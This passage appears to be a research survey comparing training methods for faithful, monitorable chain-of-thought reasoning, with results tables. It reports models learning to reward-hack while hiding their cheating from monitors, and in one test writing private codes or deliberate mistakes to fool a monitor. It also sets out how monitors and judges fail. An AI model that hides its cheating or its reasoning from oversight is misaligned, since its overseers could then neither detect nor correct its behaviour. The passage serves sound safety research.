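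Prompting for better reasoning helped much less than training. On MMLU, the best prompt, which described the test to Qwen3-235B, raised the score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Reinforcement learning on the simulator's verdicts without rewriting took more than ten hours to reach a score that training with rewriting reached in two. It also did worse on unfamiliar hints (67% against 81%). In another comparison, the method gained 27 points and verbalisation fine-tuning gained 5. That comparison seems to leave out the reinforcement learning that follows the fine-tuning, which produced much of the disclosure in the experiments by Turpin and colleagues.

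Qwen3-235B improved much less on hints that argued against an option, for example by marking it as incorrect. Its score on these rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% on hints that favoured an option. The model had learned its training examples of the negative hints perfectly, but this didn't carry over to new questions.

Hase and Potts also tried pairs without hints, in which a language model wrote a related question, such as one asking for the least instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points on average, with no gain on MMLU. On two of the four datasets, the simulator that saw only the answers improved as well, so the model's answers there had become easier to predict without its reasoning becoming more informative.

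A further experiment may explain these small gains. The researchers moved the hint to the other question, so the model had to describe in advance how it would treat a hint it hadn't seen. The trained model guessed which hint would appear and discussed only that one, which didn't help the simulator when the guess was wrong. A model that can explain the influence of a hint it has read still can't cover every change that someone might make to the question.

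### Letting other models finish the reasoning

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, leave the question unchanged and use several readers. Their method, REMUL, cuts the reasoning of the trained model (the speaker) after 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines. Three listener models then each continue from every cut to an answer of their own. The reward is the number of these nine answers that match the speaker's.

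The listeners also see the question, so on an easy one they may all match the speaker's answer whatever reasoning it wrote. The rewards are then all the same, which gives GRPO no training signal. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a mistake that all the listeners share with the speaker earns the full 9.

Training on this reward alone lowered accuracy. Even with 3 points added for a correct answer, correctness hardly improved during training. Sivakumaran and colleagues therefore train for correctness in a second stage of fine-tuning that applies only to the answer tokens. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four reasoning benchmarks.

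| Training | Accuracy | Hints acknowledged | Cutting score | Mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Listener reward | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| REMUL (two stages) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 |
| Reward for acknowledging hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.389 | 0.672 |

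The last two columns come from Lanham and colleagues' tests, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the reasoning. The hints suggested the right answer, unlike those in most studies. A response counted as acknowledging the hint if it contained a phrase such as "you think" or "I agree".

REMUL's gain in acknowledgement is weak evidence. On two of the four benchmarks, the gain is only one response, from 34 of 60 to 35 of 59 on one and from 63 of 100 to 64 of 99 on the other. The trained model also changed its answer to match the hint slightly more often, 41.8% of the time compared with 38.6%.

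The cutting score is more informative, because the reward never tested how the speaker itself answers from partial reasoning. The score rose on three of the four benchmarks. It could have fallen, since a speaker that helped its listeners by giving away the answer in the first few lines would also be able to answer early itself. The mistake score is harder to interpret, because REMUL's reasoning contained fewer phrases such as "wait" and "hold on", and a model that rechecks its work less will correct fewer planted mistakes.

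The second stage reversed part of the improvement in both scores, as one would expect from training only the answer tokens. When the reasoning points to a wrong answer, this stage still trains the model to give the right one.

Variety among the listeners seems to increase acknowledgement. On the largest benchmark, replacing them with three copies of the speaker kept the gain in accuracy but cut the gain in acknowledgement from 2.8 points to 0.7. Reasoning that only copies of the speaker can follow may rely on habits they share with it.

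### Information that a monitor can't use

A more general approach is to measure how much the reasoning reveals about the output. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a prompt leads a model to write a cheating program half the time. The reasoning provides one bit of information about cheating if it always makes clear whether the program will cheat, and none if it reads the same either way.

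A monitor usually wants to know about one property of the output, such as whether a program cheats. Call this property Y. With the prompt P, chain of thought C and answer A as before,

I(A; C | P) = I(Y; C | P) + I(A; C | Y, P)

The left side is the information the reasoning gives about the answer beyond what the prompt gives. The right side splits this into information about Y and information about the rest of the answer. A model might choose a function's name and structure in its reasoning without showing whether the function only handles the visible tests. The left side would then be large, but the reasoning would be useless for detecting cheating. Reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; C | P)), with information measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the reasoning provides 0.02 nats about cheating, the gain is at most 20 percentage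 points.

A real monitor can also fail when the reasoning contains the information it needs. Anwar and colleagues separate two causes. In an *information gap*, the monitor misjudges which output the reasoning will lead to, for example because the model writes in a private code. In an *elicitation error*, the monitor misjudges whether that output counts as cheating, perhaps because a rationalisation misled it. Using the trained model as its own monitor removes the information gap, because the model interprets the reasoning as it does when answering, but it can still make elicitation errors.

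The training reward needs no labels for cheating. It compares the probability of a rollout's answer after its own reasoning with the average probability of that answer after the reasoning of each rollout in the group:

score = ln p(answer | own reasoning) − ln(average p(answer | each rollout's reasoning))

In a group of four chains of reasoning for the same prompt, an answer might have a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average of the four is 0.3, so the score is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the score is 0. The procedure divides the score by the length of the output, then scales and caps it.

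Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks with loopholes. In mathematics, the reward program accepted any negative number. In Python, it ran only the two tests shown to the model, not the third. The third task was to translate theorems into Lean, a proof-checking language, and any statement that compiled earned the reward. Most runs also included a monitor reward, which was higher when a monitor reading the reasoning detected no cheating. An "oracle" reward, used for comparison, was higher when the reasoning led the monitor to a verdict that matched the true label. Each cell in the table gives the cheating rate, then the monitor's accuracy.

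| Reward | Mathematics | Python | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 99.1%, 31.9% | 95.7%, 92.5% | 85.1%, 16.0% |
| Task and monitor | 96.9%, 6.4% | 72.0%, 28.5% | 98.4%, 0.8% |
| Task, monitor and information | 1.3%, 94.3% | 11.9%, 88.9% | 25.8%, 51.2% |
| Task, monitor and oracle | 0.7%, 94.4% | 5.5%, 94.4% | 6.3%, 80.8% |

With the monitor reward, the models mostly learned to hide their cheating, though on mathematics and Lean much of it was already hidden without that reward. Adding the information reward cut cheating sharply on all three tasks, probably because the two rewards discourage different ways of cheating. A model can earn both by solving the problem, but it loses the monitor reward if it cheats openly, and the information reward if it cheats after a show of honest work, because the answer then doesn't follow from the reasoning.

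The improvement in monitoring is much less clear. After training with the information reward, the monitor was right 94.3% of the time on mathematics, but always answering "not cheating" would have been right 98.7% of the time. On Lean, the monitor was right 51.2% of the time, while always answering "not cheating" would have been right about 74% of the time. The experiment shows that the models cheated less, but these accuracy figures don't show that the monitor could catch the remaining cheating.

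A model could also raise its score by copying the answer into its reasoning. On Lean, the full final statement appeared in 53% of chains after training with the information reward and in none after training on a correct reward. The copies seem to have been drafts, some of which the model later revised, and deleting them barely changed the monitor's accuracy.

A more serious problem is that the model may learn a private code. In a separate test with simple equations, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for answering correctly when the monitor expected it to fail. They repeated the training five times with the information reward. One model wrote out clear working and didn't fool the monitor. Three partly succeeded in fooling it, sometimes by writing mistakes that they ignored when answering. The last wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow, and it had by far the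 highest information score, although it did badly at the equations. The score depends on how the trained model reads its own text, so a code that only this model can decode can earn the reward. Scoring the text with another model's probabilities should discourage this, but the researchers haven't tried it.

### What a reader's success shows

If a reader can predict the answer from the reasoning, the reasoning is probably close to sufficient for reaching that answer. However, the reader may also be using its own knowledge of the question. Hase and Potts address this by comparing the reader's accuracy with and without the reasoning. The reader may also be copying a conclusion from the text. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) raises this possibility for tests that pass one model's reasoning to another.

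Accurate predictions about altered questions are also some evidence that the reasoning is complete. In the Mars example, the simulator could tell that removing the comment would change the answer because the reasoning described the comment's role. This evidence covers only the alterations tested, and it depends on the reader. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their behaviour and gave the explanations to five simulators. The explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations included confident but often wrong claims about altered prompts. A developer who had used only a weak simulator would have thought the training worked.

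Neither kind of prediction shows that the answer depends causally on the reasoning. Jia and colleagues point out that transcripts alone can't establish this. GPT-OSS might settle on "four times" as soon as it reads the comment, then write an accurate account of the comment's influence. Many of Hase and Potts's training examples were produced in the same order, by starting from a fixed answer and writing reasoning to fit it. Training on those examples could still teach the model to follow its reasoning, because the answer comes after the reasoning in the text. Hase and Potts didn't test this by altering the trained model's reasoning.

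Sivakumaran and colleagues ran such tests and got mixed results. The listener reward made the reasoning easier for other models to continue and raised both measures of how much the model's answers rely on its reasoning. Yu and colleagues describe that reward as mainly a measure of sufficiency, so the rise in reliance does not simply follow from how the reward is defined. But the model rewarded for acknowledging hints did so 12.6 points more often than the untrained model, while both of its reliance scores fell. Training can therefore make a model's reasoning mention an influence more often while making its answers depend less on that reasoning.

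By contrast, the information reward swaps in other reasoning for the same prompt and checks whether the trained model's own answer becomes less likely. It therefore measures causal reliance on the reasoning, although its purpose is to help monitors. Anwar and colleagues note that a post-hoc explanation can also carry information about the output. But for a fixed prompt, only the written reasoning differs between rollouts when the model starts its answer, so the answer must depend on something in that reasoning. It may depend on very little, such as an option the model picked at random in its first line and defended in the rest of the chain.

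The score also fails to detect a model's reliance on its reasoning when every rollout reaches the same answer. A loan model that rejects an American applicant regardless of what it has written would score zero, and so would one that works through the applicant's finances and reaches the same decision every time.

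## How the methods compare on measured faithfulness

Each study used its own test of faithfulness, so readers can compare a method with its own baseline but not directly with the other methods. The table gives one main result for each method. The baseline is either ordinary GRPO training or the model before training. Where two model sizes appear, the result is for the one in brackets. A dash marks training that rewarded something other than correct answers. Confidence shaping comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). CIR appears twice because Yu and colleagues tested it again in their study of CRoS.

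| Method | What it scores | Extra models in training | Largest model trained | Faithfulness measure | Result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shaping | Answer probability | None | 8B (7B) | Responses that mention a hint, AIME | GRPO 15.2% → 22.2% | 32.2% → 35.1% |
| CIR, original study | Answer probability | None | 3B | CIR and SR | Both generally rose | About the same |
| CIR, CRoS study | Answer probability | None | 4B | Hint acknowledgement | GRPO 18.8% → 10.7% | 41.8% → 34.2% |
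| Early answering | Forced answers | None | 4B | Hint acknowledgement | GRPO 18.8% → 4.8% | 41.8% → 34.2% |
| CRoS | Answer probability | Frozen copy | 12B (4B) | Hint acknowledgement | GRPO 18.8% → 34.0% | 41.8% → 46.8% |
| Dependence bonus | Forced decisions | None | 8B | Dependence gap | GRPO 0.029 → 0.084 | Macro-F1 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Information reward | Answer probability | Monitor, for a separate reward | 120B (7B) | Monitor's accuracy, mathematics | Task and monitor rewards 6.4% → 94.3% | Cheating 96.9% → 1.3% |
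| ProFIL | Activations | Frozen copy, probe | 8B | Separate judge's faithful share, LiveCodeBench | GRPO 49% → 73% | 21.4% → 18.3% |
| CoT Gradient | Update path | None | 12B (7B) | Explicit mentions of followed hints | Steady, but fell with GRPO | About the same |
| VFT | Text | Rewriting model | 8B | Hint acknowledgement, new hints | GRPO 11% → 94% | – |
| Disclosure reward | Text | Judge | 24B | MonitorBench, lower and upper scores | Untrained 36.6 to 45.8 → 61.6 to 76.3 | – |
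| Counterfactual simulation training | Text | Simulator, rewriting copy | 235B (120B) | Simulator's score | 31 to 48 points above untrained | Usually 1 or 2 points lower |
| REMUL | Text | Three listeners | 14B | Hint acknowledgement | Untrained 65.9% → 68.4% | 51.3% → 53.0% |
| Reward Description Training | Text | Model that describes the reward | 120B | Share of hacks caught | GRPO 18% → 85% | – |

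The text-level methods all need another language model during training. Jia and colleagues' methods change the update and don't need one, which they count as an advantage. The information reward uses only the trained model's own probabilities, although Jia and colleagues list it among the methods that need a monitor. The oracle reward that Anwar and colleagues tested alongside it does need one.

Whether a method seems to work can depend on the baseline. The dependence bonus produced a larger dependence gap than the accuracy reward, but the untrained model had the largest gap, 0.126. REMUL was 1.7 points more accurate than the untrained model but 1.0 point less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers.

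### Why the percentages can't be ranked

How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. In Yu and colleagues' tests, CRoS scored 13.0% on user suggestions, below the untrained model's average of 20.2% over all four kinds of hint.

The direction of a measured change can also depend on how acknowledgement is counted. Outcome training slightly lowered acknowledgement, from 20.2% to 18.8%, when Yu and colleagues measured it with a judge model, but slightly raised it, from 12.1% to 13.3%, when they used a stricter keyword count.

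Within this one study, the ranking of the methods depends on the denominator. By acknowledgement rate, CRoS ranks first of the seven models and SR fifth. But an overseer may care more about how often a model follows a hint without saying so. By the same rough estimate as before, the untrained model silently follows 85 hints in 1,000, SR 92, outcome rewards alone 113, adding mistakes 133, CRoS 144, early answering 147 and CIR 171. On this measure, SR ranks second and CRoS fifth.

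The starting model also affects how much a method can improve faithfulness. Jia and Mu found that mistakes planted in the reasoning carried through to the answer more often in Llama than in Gemma on the same tasks. They measure a task's difficulty by the model's accuracy on it, so their results don't separate hard tasks from weak models. A weak model may therefore already show high causal reliance on its reasoning before a method is used to train it.

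Several of the results also come from a single training run per method. Mendi and Bent's six runs showed how much a score can change with the random seed alone.

### Comparisons within one setting

No experiment in the table trains the same model once on its early confidence or activations and once to disclose influences or help a simulator, though two come fairly close.

Yu and colleagues compared two rewards based on cutting the reasoning short, CIR and early answering, with SR, which checks whether a reader can get the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. Models trained with SR acknowledged hints more often (13.3%) than those trained with CIR or early answering, but less often than those trained with outcome rewards alone. However, SR doesn't require a model to disclose a hint, since reasoning can determine the answer without mentioning one. Yu and colleagues also used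 the untrained Gemma 3 4B as the reader, which is weaker than the GPT-4o-mini used in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

The comparison by Anwar and colleagues is closer to what an overseer would want. Their information reward comes from answer probabilities, and their oracle reward comes from a monitor's verdicts. In mathematics, the monitor was almost equally accurate after training with either reward. With the information reward, it was less accurate in Python and much less accurate in Lean. However, the oracle reward needs correct labels, and it trains for the same accuracy that the researchers used to grade both methods. The information reward also compares different chains of reasoning for the same prompt, so its results provide little evidence about signals that track early confidence.

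Other studies compared only similar methods. Jia and colleagues compared four changes to the update, and Hase and Potts compared their simulation training with VFT. Sivakumaran and colleagues compared two text-level rewards, and which one did better depended on the measure.

### Why confidence shaping and cut-off rewards disagree

Confidence shaping raised the share of responses that mention a hint, while early answering and CIR lowered hint acknowledgement. These results seem to conflict because all three methods use answers that the model is forced to give from partial reasoning.

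One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that confidence shaping rewards the model only when the forced answers become correct as the reasoning goes on. If so, reasoning without content should earn no reward. To check this against the formulas, suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.1 until the reasoning reaches it and 0.95 afterwards. Consider three rollouts that all end on the right answer. In the first, the model works out the answer just after the halfway point. In the second, it writes vague text and states a lucky guess in the last line of its reasoning. In the third, it writes vague text, states no answer in its reasoning, and then guesses correctly. The table shows the average score each rollout would earn before any weighting.

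| Reasoning | Early answering | CIR | Confidence shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the answer halfway | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Vague, states a guess at the end | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Vague, never states an answer | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Early answering rewards vague text more than working out the answer, and so does CIR if the model writes its guess at the end. Confidence shaping rewards working out the answer most. The explanation needs a small correction, because vague reasoning can still earn some reward from confidence shaping if it ends with a correct guess, though useful reasoning earns more. This fits the results of Yu and colleagues, who found short, uninformative chains after training with the other two rewards and partly blamed these chains for the fall in acknowledgement.

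The strength of the rewards could also explain the difference. Yu and colleagues added each reward before GRPO divided by the spread within the group. When all eight rollouts are right, this division magnifies even tiny differences in CIR. Gai and colleagues made their adjustment after the division. They also trained their mathematics models on problems that the starting model solved less than 40% of the time, so groups of eight correct rollouts should be rarer.

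The two studies may not conflict, because they counted different things. Suppose that out of 100 responses from a model trained with GRPO, 40 follow the hint and 10 of those admit it, while another 5 mention the hint and reject it. Then 15% of responses mention the hint, and the acknowledgement rate is 25% (10 of 40). After confidence shaping, perhaps 20 follow the hint and 3 of those admit it, while another 19 mention the hint and reject it. Mentions have then risen to 22%, but the acknowledgement rate has fallen to 15% (3 of 20). The published figures from Gai and colleagues are compatible with a change like this, which would still be an improvement because the model would follow fewer hints.

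Training Gemma 3 4B with confidence shaping on Yu and colleagues' puzzles, then giving it their hint test, would directly test the explanation from the formulas. If that explanation is right, the model's reasoning should stay informative, and the rate at which it acknowledges hints shouldn't fall sharply.

### Faithful reasoning that doesn't mention a hint

Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation is spread across many activations at once, so a sequence of words describing it has to leave things out. On multi-step reasoning questions, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, and in some models more than half did.

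They also found that larger budgets at the time of answering could raise hint mentions to as much as 90% in some settings, and they suggest that tight token limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness. If their measure, faithful@k, works like pass@k, which counts a problem as solved when any of k attempts succeeds, the high figures may overstate how often a single chain mentions the hint. A model that mentions a hint in 20% of its chains would mention it at least once in ten chains 89% of the time, but an overseer who reads only one chain would see no mention of it 80% of the time.

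The argument matters most for the causal methods, because a method could make answers depend more on the reasoning without making the model mention hints more often, and a hint test would miss that improvement. CRoS and confidence shaping were both meant to increase this dependence, but the main evidence for their faithfulness is how often models mention hints.

Tests of causal reliance have the opposite weakness. Jia and Mu point out that a model may have described its computation correctly even if damaging its written reasoning doesn't change its answer.

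Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, are more sceptical than Zaman and Srivastava. They hold that current chains of thought are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In practice, the two positions are fairly close. Barez and colleagues would keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, as long as researchers verify them by other means and report the results. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful, and they recommend adding causal mediation and tests with corrupted reasoning. On either view, a hint acknowledgement rate alone isn't enough to choose between training methods.

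### Judges and broader tests

Many of the measures rely on a language model to judge the reasoning. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) is a benchmark that tests such judges on causal faithfulness and coverage separately. Anwar and colleagues' results show why the distinction matters. They had GPT-5.4-mini rate coverage (how fully the reasoning explains the final answer) on a scale from 0 to 4. In mathematics, adding the monitor reward raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27, although the model still cheated in 97% of its responses and the monitor hardly ever noticed. Adding the information reward almost ended the cheating but raised coverage only to 3.33. The judge was probably responding to how complete the working looked, which a model learns to fake when training penalises visible cheating.

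Agreement between judges is only modestly reassuring. When Gai and colleagues replaced o3-mini with DeepSeek-R1 on common-sense questions, the two judges agreed on whether a response contained any flaw 83.8% of the time. If each had flagged a fifth of the responses at random, they would have agreed 68% of the time. Both judges could also miss the same kinds of flaws.

Broader test suites make a result less dependent on one kind of hint. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, uses three kinds of test, in which a monitor has to tell whether a change to the prompt affected the output, how the model reached its answer, or whether the output has some property, such as exploiting a loophole. MonitorBench, by Han Wang and colleagues, also covers a range of tasks.

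None of the table's results for causal methods comes from either suite. Yu and colleagues name reward hacking and sandbagging as situations that future evaluations could cover. Testing the causal methods on these suites would make more of the results comparable. But a truthful explanation written after the decision would also score well, so a fair comparison would also need to test whether the written reasoning causes the action.

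### Methods graded on what they trained

A method has an advantage when researchers grade it by the same measure it uses in training. This applies to CIR rewards graded by CIR, simulation training graded by a simulator, and ProFIL graded by its own probe.

ProFIL's measured improvement depends heavily on the threshold applied to the probe's scores. The headline figure, an estimated 72% fall in surplus reasoning on LiveCodeBench, counts only scores of at least 0.9, the most favourable of four thresholds. According to the figures in *Drop the Act*, the fall is 60% with a threshold of 0.5, 36% with 0.2 and 17% with 0.05.

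A separate judge, without access to the probe's scores, compared pairs of responses from ordinary GRPO and ProFIL and picked the one with more padding for its length. It picked the ordinary GRPO response 57% of the time on LiveCodeBench (50% would mean no difference) and 71% of the time on GSM8K, even though the probe had found almost no surplus to remove on GSM8K. Both measures favor ProFIL, but they differ on which benchmark it improved most.

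Training on a measure can also make it less useful as a warning. When Anwar and colleagues trained with only the task and monitor rewards, the rank correlation between their information score and the monitor's accuracy was 0.93 in Python and 0.87 in mathematics. When they added the information reward, the correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.04. Part of the drop is harmless, because two quantities that both stay high have little room to vary. Still, a developer who trained on the information score could no longer use it to tell how well the monitor was doing.

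Their largest experiment shows a similar gap. They trained GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA, and the information reward produced a higher information score than the task reward (0.051 against 0.039). Coverage was about 3.8 out of 4 with either reward, so it had little room to improve. Accuracy was 81.6% with the information reward and 91.4% with the task reward, but this gap disappeared when the prompt explained how the scoring worked, so the method may not reliably reduce accuracy.

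Sometimes a measure close to the training method does agree with behaviour. On the code repair task, the three methods that brought lookup tables into the reasoning (CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT) all had lower prompt shares than ordinary GRPO and the gradient mask that Jia and colleagues tested. The gradient mask did not do well on this measure, even though both concern gradients between the answer and the prompt.
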